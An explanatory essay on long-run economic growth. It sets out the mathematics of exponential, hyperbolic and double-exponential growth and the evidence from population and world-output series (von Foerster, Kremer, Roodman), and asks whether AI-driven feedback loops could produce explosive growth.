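# Hyperbolic economic growth and whether growth laws predict an acceleration from AI

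## What economists measure when they measure growth

Economic growth is the increase in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Economists have a rough record of it for the whole world going back about twelve thousand years, and a much better one for rich countries since the nineteenth century. The two records suggest different futures. In the long record, the world economy has grown faster as it has grown larger. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) estimates that its growth rate first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. In the United States, however, output per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years and shows no sign of speeding up.

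If the long acceleration continues, growth will reach 30 percent a year within a few decades. That is about ten times the recent pace, and Davidson, who wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls anything faster "explosive growth". If the steady American trend continues instead, growth will be 2 percent a year until 2100, plus a little for population growth and for poorer countries catching up. On the data alone, Davidson would put some weight on both projections. The steady trend deserves more weight for the near future because its data are recent and good, but the acceleration gains weight over longer horizons because it rests on a longer series.

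The disagreement matters in practice because of artificial intelligence (AI). Until now, people have done the inventing. If machines could do research and most other work, the old acceleration might resume, or AI might be just another in a long series of big inventions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. Jones's talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) also covers the possibility that AI only keeps the 2 percent trend going for another 50 years, because good ideas are getting harder to find and growth would slow without a new one. It is unclear which of the two regularities, if either, is the better guide to an economy with such machines.

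### Total output and output per person

The two regularities concern different quantities. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists remove the effect of inflation before comparing years. A bakery that sells 1,000 loaves at $2 in one year and 1,000 loaves at $3 in the next takes in 50% more money but produces no more bread. Real output is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product (GWP) is real output for the whole world.

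The figure for recent years comes from national statistics, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) makes comparable across countries, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. In October 2026 the IMF expected world output to grow by 3.1 percent that year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Nobody kept economic accounts in the Stone Age, so the early figures for gross world product (GWP) are estimates. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts the series in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the estimated cost of a year's bare subsistence. By 2019 GWP had reached $74 trillion, some 46,000 times as much. Both totals are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so for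 most of the series GWP growth is mostly population growth.

Output per person is total output divided by population. For small changes, the growth rates of population and output per person add up, so if population grows by 1 percent and output per person by 2 percent, total output grows by about 3 percent. Forecasters often split GWP growth into population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth of output per person at the "frontier", meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes. They usually use the United States to represent the frontier.

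Distinguishing total output from output per person doesn't resolve the conflict. Davidson finds that growth in output per person in the leading countries also sped up over the long run, and even over the past 300 years, before it settled at its modern pace. The disagreement is mainly about which period to rely on.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the year's increase divided by the level at the start of the year. An economy that goes from $100 billion to $103 billion in a year has grown by 3 percent. Small percentages are easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double if the rate stays the same. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives roughly the doubling time.

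The rule comes from compounding. At a constant rate g, output doubles after T years when (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and for small g the logarithm of 1 + g is close to g. So T is about 69 divided by the percentage rate, and people use 70 because it divides more easily. At 30 percent the rule is slightly low, giving 2.3 years instead of the exact 2.6.

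| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 0.3% | World output around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 3% | World output around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | 22% | US output per person over the past 150 years |
| 3% | about 23 years | 34% | World output, roughly, today |
| 30% | under 3 years | nearly 14-fold | The threshold for explosive growth |

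The rule also converts a doubling time into a growth rate. Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, and 70 divided by 19 gives growth of about 3.7 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, GWP would have doubled before the end of 2002.

Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. The yearly additions still get larger, since 3 percent of a bigger economy is more. In the long record, the percentage itself has risen, so doublings have tended to take less and less time. Growth is hyperbolic if the percentage rises as a power of the economy's size, so that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists usually draw output on a ratio scale, where equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiples, such as $4,000, $8,000 and $16,000. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and accelerating growth is a line that bends upwards.

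### Productivity, and why ideas are different

Output can rise because more people work, because they have more machines, or because they have found better ways of doing things. Economists use productivity, which is output per unit of input, to tell these apart. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. According to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, it grew in the United States by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, by about 1.5 percent in the 2010s and by about 2.2 percent from mid-2022 on. But labour productivity also rises when workers get bigger machines, even without any new knowledge. Total factor productivity accounts for this by measuring output per unit of all the inputs combined (labour, capital and materials), so in principle it rises only when the same inputs yield more. Nobody has a good count of ideas, and total factor productivity is about the closest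 statistical measure of them.

Both measures are ratios, and either the numerator or the denominator can be wrong. Suppose a company pays a team to redesign its organisation around AI. The accounts would count an office building built by the same team as output, but they record the redesign only as a cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies reorganise, and too high later, when the new organisation helps produce output but isn't counted as an input. Syverson's work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock on earlier technologies found that the period of understated productivity could last well beyond a decade.

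Growth theory treats ideas differently from most other inputs because ideas are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't get in the way of another's. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of the subject in 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for doing so. An idea here is a set of instructions for making or doing something, such as a recipe, a design or a piece of code. Most inputs are rival, since two people cannot, for example, use the same hour of a surgeon's time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives one of Romer's favourite examples of a nonrival idea, oral rehydration therapy. Dissolving some cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in water, in the right proportions, saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration from diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate packet of salts, but the same formula works for any number of children.

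The bakery example shows how this affects growth. Suppose ten bakers and two ovens make its 1,000 loaves. If the owner builds an exact copy across the street, doubling the bakers, ovens and flour, the two bakeries make 2,000 loaves. Nobody has to invent the recipe again. If somebody then finds a better method that lets every baker and oven make twice as many loaves, the two bakeries make 4,000. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well quadruples it.

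Let A be the stock of ideas, X all the rival inputs and F(A, X) the output they produce. Copying the bakery doubles its output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which economists call constant returns to scale. If more knowledge is useful at all, F(2A, 2X) must then be larger than 2F(A, X), which they call increasing returns. Whether output rises exactly fourfold depends on how one measures ideas, but Romer's argument requires only that it more than double. The argument also uses copying as a benchmark, even though nobody can duplicate some inputs, such as the world's farmland.

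Roodman applies this arithmetic over several generations. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to raise each of the four stocks from 1 to 2, so output rises to 4. It can then invest four times as much, which raises each stock from 2 to 6 and output to 36. After another generation, the stocks reach 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49. If technology stays at 1 while the other stocks grow, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

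The reasoning here depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a unit of investment produces as much new technology in the third generation as in the first, although many economists think ideas get harder to find. The second is that extra output leads to more workers, which was roughly true for most of history but is not true of rich countries now.

### Three meanings of "growth law"

A growth law is a simple equation that relates an economy's growth rate to its size, its inputs or time, and is said to hold over a long period. People use the phrase for three different claims that are easy to confuse.

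A growth law is sometimes only a curve that fits the data. Roodman compares this kind of law to IHME, a well-known forecasting model from early in the coronavirus pandemic. Its builders took the hump shape of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, fitted the first part of the hump to American figures and projected the rest. The model did not represent how one person infects another. Such a curve can fit the data very well, but the fit is the only reason to believe it.

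A growth law can also be a mechanism, an account of causes that would produce the curve. The usual candidate for the long acceleration is a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. A mechanism has consequences beyond the data that suggested it, so it can be tested in more ways. If this one is right, growth should stop accelerating when a link in the loop breaks. One broke around 1880, when people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer meant more people. Growth there has been roughly constant since about 1900, as Davidson points out. The mechanism therefore fits both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, which is evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if economists had predicted the steady growth, but they already knew about it when they built these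 models.

A forecast also assumes that the mechanism behind past growth will keep working, which is a separate question from how well the curve fits. The curve that Roodman fitted to GWP gives infinite output in 2047 if extended, but Roodman does not expect that and remarks that "history need not repeat itself". The same caution applies to the record of steady growth. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, says that projecting 2 percent growth into the future is a simple forecast that has worked very well, then lists reasons why growth might be slower or faster.

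A growth law can hold for a while and then fail. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a clear example from biology in a discussion of AI systems that improve AI systems. If an animal population grows in proportion to its size A, then dA/dt = kA, and growth is exponential. Overcrowding adds a second term, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the largest population that the habitat can support. While A is far below K, the second term is small and the two equations give nearly the same path. As A approaches K, the second term nearly cancels the first, and the population levels off. The exponential equation describes and explains the early years well, but nobody can work out K from those years unless the measurements are extremely precise.

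The case for an acceleration from AI is a claim about the mechanism of growth. Davidson proposes that AI systems could take the place people used to have in the loop, so that more ideas bring more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those produce more ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar loop through computing power: more capable AI raises output, and the extra output finances more computing power, which makes AI more capable again. In that model, "output" can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. A good fit to twelve thousand years of world output can't show whether the AI loop would be stronger or weaker than the old one, because for nearly all of that time every new idea came from a person.

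## The equations of exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential and hyperbolic growth can come from the same equation. Let y be the size of an economy and g its growth rate. Then

g = s × y^B,

where s is a constant that sets the pace and B is the feedback exponent. Doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^B. If B is 0, size makes no difference, because 2^0 is 1. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. At 0.55, the value that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates from world output since 10,000 BCE, it grows about 1.5 times as fast.

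Roodman recounts an argument for why B might not be zero from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who applied this equation to world population in 1960. If two islands of equal size each grow at 2 percent a year and B is 0, their joint economy still grows at 2 percent after a bridge connects them. Exponential growth therefore requires that people not affect one another, but they do, by copying inventions and competing for land. If copying matters more, the joined islands grow faster than before, and B is above zero. If competition matters more, B is below zero and growth slows as the economy gets larger.

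### Solving for the blow-up date

The yearly increase, dy/dt, is g × y, or s × y^(1+B). When B is 0, this becomes dy/dt = s × y. The solution is exponential growth, y = y₀ × e^(st), where y₀ is output at the start. Output eventually passes every level, but it is finite on every date.

When B is above zero, the easiest quantity to follow is 1/g. At 3 percent growth, 1/g is about 33 years, which is how long the economy would take to add its own present size if the yearly increase stayed fixed. From the growth equation, 1/g = y^(−B)/s. Differentiating this gives

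d(1/g)/dt = −(B/s) × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −B,

because dy/dt is s × y^(1+B) and the other terms cancel. So 1/g falls by B every year, whatever the size of the economy. When it reaches zero, the growth rate is infinite and so is output. The time left until the blow-up date is therefore

1/(B × g).

If growth starts at 3 percent and B = 1, 1/g starts at 33 years and falls by one year each year, so the blow-up is 33 years away. The blow-up is 61 years away if B = 0.55 and 333 years away if B = 0.1. The solution is y = y₀ × (1 − B × g₀ × t)^(−1/B), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. For B = 1, output is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up, and the graph is a hyperbola.

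| Feedback exponent B | Growth rate after the economy has doubled once | Years to the blow-up date | Years until growth reaches 30% | Size of the economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | never | never | – |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 | 300 | 10 billion times today's |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 | 55 | 66 times today's |
| 1 | 6% | 33 | 30 | 10 times today's |

Growth reaches 30 percent when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which always takes nine-tenths of the time to the blow-up date. The last column shows that the lower the exponent, the larger the economy must become to reach that rate. With B = 0.1, growth becomes explosive only after the economy has grown by a factor of ten billion, and some physical limit would very probably stop it long before then.

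Output can become infinite by a fixed date because each doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. With B = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, the one after that 4.2, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 33 years in total. With B = 0.55, the first three doublings take about 19, 13 and 9 years.

Even a very small exponent eventually leads to a blow-up, which is a problem for theories meant to produce steady growth. Robert Solow, who built the standard model of economic growth in the 1950s, raised this problem about newer theories in which output is exactly proportional to capital, a term that can cover skills and knowledge as well as machines. Those theories produce exponential growth. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) asked what happens if 20 percent more capital yields a little over 21 percent more output instead of exactly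 20, which corresponds to B = 0.05. If people invest a tenth of output and the economy starts with one unit of capital per unit of output, capital initially grows at 10 percent a year. The formula then gives 1/(0.05 × 0.1), or 200 years to infinite output.

Solow thought that such a small departure might be impossible to detect in data. A small departure in the other direction, towards diminishing returns, makes growth fade. So these theories give steady growth only if B is exactly zero, and Solow compared counting on that to believing in the tooth fairy. Economists call such a case a knife-edge.

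### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the capability of AI systems and r is B + 1. Under this equation, if A grows faster than exponentially, it reaches infinity in finite time. But economists use a power of A largely because it is convenient, so Ord replaces it with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks which functions make A reach infinity in finite time.

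The method is to add up the time that the climb takes. If A is rising by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A reaches infinity on a definite date if this integral converges (adds up to a finite number). Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but never becomes infinite. Ord calls convergence of the integral the blow-up condition (f must also stay positive, or A would stop growing before reaching infinity). For a power of A with B above zero, the integral is 1/(B × g), as before.

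If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so growth is faster than any exponential. But there is no blow-up date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is called double-exponential growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number of digits in A roughly doubles at regular intervals.

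Hyperbolic and double-exponential growth would be hard to tell apart in their early stages. Suppose one economy grows hyperbolically with B = 0.55 and another grows double-exponentially. Both growth rates start at 3 percent a year and initially rise equally fast. After 20 years the first economy is growing at 4.5 percent and the second at 4.2 percent, a gap that ordinary booms and recessions would hide. The first economy's growth rate reaches 30 percent after 55 years and becomes infinite six years later. The second's takes about 140 years to reach 30 percent and never becomes infinite. Ord concludes that, unless the form of f is known, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching blow-up.

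Functions such as A log A fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and a blow-up, since A × (log A)² already satisfies the blow-up condition. Ord gives an example in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. However, any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of this range, and Ord regards the case as little more than an interesting footnote for continuous equations.

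Roodman describes a 1988 model of the feedback loop between people and ideas by the demographer Ronald Lee, who made each growth rate depend on the logarithms of population and technology. The solutions are double exponentials, which grow faster than exponentials but never reach infinity in finite time. When Michael Kremer rebuilt the model in 1993 with a more common production function, the equation for population became hyperbolic and had a blow-up date. The two models describe much the same loop, so whether there was a blow-up date depended on the form chosen for the equations, and historical data are a weak guide to that choice.

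Solow had used the same integral in a footnote, where he correctly notes that it diverges for some functions that curve upwards. In the main text, however, he states that capital becomes infinite in finite time whenever its growth rate rises with its size. The equation dA/dt = A log A is a counterexample. Ord warns against the same inference in AI research, where growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months might look like the start of a hyperbola. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is always finite.

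The integral also applies when two quantities feed each other. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, considers an economy where ideas raise output, and with it investment in capital, while capital helps to produce ideas. Each quantity has diminishing returns on its own. Suppose that capital tends to grow a times as fast as the ideas that drive it, and that ideas tend to grow b times as fast as the capital that drives them. The pair has a blow-up date if a × b is above 1, settles into exponential growth if it is exactly 1, and does not blow up if it is below 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.5, for example, the product is 1.2, so there is a blow-up date even though a is below 1. Jones and two co-authors had published a faulty proof of this condition in 2019. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced the shorter proof that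 uses the integral.

Real economies have more than two such quantities. Roodman shows that when a system of several inputs blows up, all of them do so on the same date, and that close to this date a separate one-variable equation describes each input well. Any forecaster would be using the single equation far from the blow-up date, where it is less reliable.

### Growth in rounds

All these equations assume continuous feedback, in which an invention immediately raises the rate of further invention. In a real economy the feedback takes time, because somebody has to develop an invention and firms have to adopt it before the extra output can fund more research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that a blow-up is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

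Consider first a loop in which every round takes equally long. If A stands at some level after one round, the next round adds f(A) to it:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

Only a finite number of rounds have taken place by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite, however steep the function f is.

Roodman's example economy, in which each input goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, follows this rule with f(A) = A². The next two values are 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after ten generations the number has more than 200 digits, which is double-exponential growth. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same point, reaches infinity after one generation, when the economy that grows in rounds has only gone from 1 to 2. Roodman also notes that "time lags forestall infinities".

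The rounds may also get shorter as technology improves. The conclusion still holds if they have a minimum length, such as a day, and it can hold even without one. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their lengths shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight, so infinitely many rounds would take forever. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them are over within two years.

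Ord calls the requirement that the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps. If it holds, A becomes infinite in finite time as long as it grows without limit from round to round, and adding 1 each round is enough. Both requirements are necessary, and exceeding one by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A soon becomes too large to write down, but it never becomes infinite in finite time, because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the rounds are very slightly shorter, but all of them finish within about 101 years, and A is infinite by then.

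A shrinking doubling time is not enough to make output infinite in a finite time. For example, two rounds of growth might each take two years. If the first multiplies output by 4 and the second by 16, the doubling time falls from one year to six months. It can keep falling towards zero in this way, but output stays finite at every date as long as each round still takes two years.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model in which the rounds get shorter. In Ord's simplified version, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, but it also makes them run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite four years after the AI systems take over.

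The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is continuous and includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Spending adds researchers at the rate dc/dt = R × x. Researchers improve computers, and the growth rate of x is proportional to c. Solomonoff sets the constant of proportionality so that the human community alone would double x every four years. When c is large, these two equations reduce to hyperbolic growth of c with B = 1.

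If R is 1, a year of spending would be enough to match the human community even at constant prices, and Solomonoff's blow-up comes in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, the blow-up takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99 percent delays it by less than 17 years because the feedback soon matters more than the budget. The model depends on each improvement in computing requiring no more research than the last. But as Ord points out, progress in chips has taken more and more labour and capital, and a new generation of chips takes time to build however fast the designers think.

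Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. This is a good reason not to expect infinite growth, but a weak reason to rule out explosive growth. Suppose each generation raises output by 10 percent, and the generation time shortens from three years to a minimum of three months. Growth then climbs from about 3 percent a year to 46 percent and stays there, so the economy ends up on a much faster exponential. During the climb, a hyperbola might fit the output data well.

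### What an infinity in a model means

Output cannot be infinite, so a model that predicts infinite output on a certain date must be wrong about that date. The implication for earlier dates is less clear. Solow distinguishes a quantity that eventually passes every bound from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas", and adds that nobody should take such dates literally. The blow-up is mainly evidence that the theories are fragile, because they give sensible results only when a parameter has exactly the right value.

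Roodman replies that Solow's own model avoids the problem only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how rich the economy is or how much it spends on research. Once output can affect technology and every other input, the model almost never produces steady growth, and a blow-up becomes the normal result. A modeller can thus either leave the source of steady growth unexplained or explain the source of growth but have growth go to infinity, and neither option is satisfactory.

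Exponential growth also becomes absurd if it continues long enough. At 3 percent a year, output would multiply over 10,000 years by a number with 129 digits. Economists still use the exponential equation for periods in which it works. A hyperbolic equation can be useful in the same way, though it will probably fail sooner. Ord points out that it might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of levels. In the example with B = 1, output has grown tenfold and growth has reached 30 percent a year by year 30. The equation could fail completely in year 31, and the prediction of explosive growth would still have been right. Ruling out explosive growth therefore requires a limit that takes effect before year 30, not just the fact that output can't become infinite in year 33.

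Some infinities are harmless because they come from the choice of measure. If engineers remove a machine's last cause of failure, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though its success rate may have risen only from 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord uses this example to warn about some measures of AI capability. The choice of measure can't explain an infinite gross world product, which would mean infinite quantities of goods and services.

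Roodman reads the infinities as signs of instability. When a system's growth rate rises with its size, small differences can be magnified into a rise or a fall. Roodman's technical paper simulates two economies that start with the same population but slightly different stocks of technology, capital and skills, each set at 0.03117 in the first economy and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy stagnates for a long time and then blows up around the year 1800. In the second, wear and tear outpaces investment and the economy never escapes poverty. Another simulation adds natural resources that production uses up. Output takes off, resources plunge, and output then falls too.

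On this reading, the equation indicates only that steady growth is unlikely to last, and the blow-up date is not a forecast. That makes the claim easier to defend but much harder to test, because a boom, a collapse or a mixture of the two would all support it. Roodman also concedes that the simulations hold people's behaviour fixed. A society that saw its resources running out could change how it produces and what it invests in, but the equations do not allow for such changes.

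## The evidence for hyperbolic growth in population and world output

World population was the first long series to which anyone fitted the hyperbolic equation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published the fit in *Science* as *Doomsday* (1960). They thought that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, might multiply faster as they become more crowded, because people can communicate and form larger coalitions against natural hazards.

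They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering about 100 generations from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out figures that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date. The feedback exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, and the blow-up date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The decimal 0.87 falls in mid-November, and the engineers settled on Friday the 13th. According to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile from the university's alumni association, this was also von Foerster's birthday.

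The date was a joke, but the engineers seriously expected people to run out of room before they ran out of food, because food production had kept up with population for 100 generations. They recommended reducing the average family to just over two children. To show that the date was stable, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors are weaker support than they seem, because the date was also getting closer. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors would both have been about a quarter of the time remaining.

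The date passed last month, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. But a comparison with the population series in Roodman's technical paper shows that the number of people stayed close to the curve long after growth peaked.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
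| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

In 1968 the equation predicted growth of only 1.7 percent, and the real population was growing faster. In 1990, 22 years after growth had begun to slow, the population was still above the predicted level. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it slightly above the prediction even in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. A quantity can thus stay near a hyperbolic curve for decades after it stops growing hyperbolically, and the change shows up much sooner in its growth rate than in its level.

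Von Foerster's 1960 paper makes only the general point about communication. It has no model in which more people make more inventions, which then support more people. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular account of this episode, credits him with that idea. The economist Michael Kremer worked out a version of it three decades later.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two old ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until living standards fall back to subsistence. The second is that each person has some chance of inventing something, which everyone else can then use.

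Let L be the population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × L^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A / L^(1−α). People multiply when this is above some subsistence level m and die off when it is below, so population settles where

L^(1−α) = A / m.

Kremer suggests that 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, might be about one-third. Doubling the level of technology, A, then raises the population eightfold. More generally, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

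For the second idea, Kremer assumes that everyone is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then δ × L, where δ measures how inventive each person is. Together, the two assumptions give

growth rate of population = δ × L / (1−α).

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, almost exactly the value the engineers had found. It applies to the world as a whole, or to any region whose people learn from one another, so it does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from everywhere.

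The assumption about invention is quite optimistic, because it implies that a person today raises technology by the same percentage as a person in the Stone Age. Kremer also considers a more general version proposed by Charles Jones. It is now the usual idea production function, the equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The duplication parameter λ is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and lower if they partly repeat one another's work. The difficulty parameter β is zero in the simple model and higher if ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Since A is proportional to L^(1−α) in this economy, the feedback exponent becomes

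B = λ − β × (1−α).

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With a land share of one-third, B is 2/3, and growth is still hyperbolic. Acceleration would stop only if β reached 3. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, as long as extra output still leads to a larger population.

### A million years of population estimates

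Kremer tests the model on population estimates that run from 125,000 early humans a million years ago to 5.3 billion people in 1990. The figures before 10,000 BCE come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, and most of the later ones from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s.

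Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra population growth. As the model predicts, a line through the data passes close to zero growth at zero population. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03 with a standard error of 0.08, although other samples and weightings gave values from 0.9 to 1.4. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but that figure depends heavily on the twentieth century, when both population and growth were highest. It falls to 62 percent when longer periods get more weight. The estimates also show long interruptions in growth, with no increase in world population during the century of the Mongol conquests and a decline during the century of the Black Death.

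The early population estimates are very rough, and the next section takes up the objections to them. Random errors, however, would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate is too low, growth afterward looks too fast, so errors make small populations seem to grow quickly. Kremer nevertheless finds that larger populations grew faster. It would be a worse problem if the compilers had filled gaps in the data to fit an assumed accelerating curve, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have thought of history as bursts of growth after major inventions, with pauses in between.

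The correlation does not prove that people caused the acceleration. Technology might have sped up by itself, with each invention making the next ones easier, and population might have followed. Kremer first replies that the growth rate of technology would then have to rise with the cube of its level to match the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which clearly did not happen. His second reply compares regions that probably started with similar technology but had different numbers of potential inventors.

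### Regions cut off after the ice age

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea flooded several land bridges and divided humanity into groups that had almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. If the groups began with similar technology and population density, those with more land also had more people. They should have invented more, and so had better technology and denser populations by 1500. Kremer compares five of the separated regions.

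| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

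Those odds assume that the regions differed in nothing else that mattered. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would help its people even if their number had no effect on invention. The model also predicts the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. When Kremer set the inventiveness of each person to give the right density for Europe, Asia and Africa, the model gave 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The required inventiveness was also more than six times the value implied by the million-year series. Kremer suggests that part of the discrepancy comes from poor data and from treating Africa south of the Sahara as fully connected to Europe and Asia. The comparison is good evidence that larger populations advanced faster, but it gives little indication of how much faster.

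Kremer's fuller model also accounts for the recent fall in population growth. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise and birth rates fall. After that, population is a poor measure of the size of the economy, so a test of hyperbolic growth needs a time series of output.

### A model of world output with random shocks

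Roodman chose gross world product (GWP) because output seems to indicate a society's capacity to innovate better than population does. He built the series mostly by multiplying the population estimates that Kremer used by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person. In 1990 dollars, the series puts GWP at $78 billion in the year 1, $120 billion in 1000 and $741 billion in 1820. Maddison provides figures for only two years before 1500, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

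The model adds two terms to the growth equation. Roodman's technical paper gives the idea informally as

growth rate = s × y^B + c + random shock,

where y is GWP and c is a constant rate of decay or improvement. A shock arrives at every instant, and its effects last. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because growth depends on size. Kremer's statistical method had added a separate error to each period and so ignored these knock-on effects. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, the estimates from the new method were scattered only about a third as widely.

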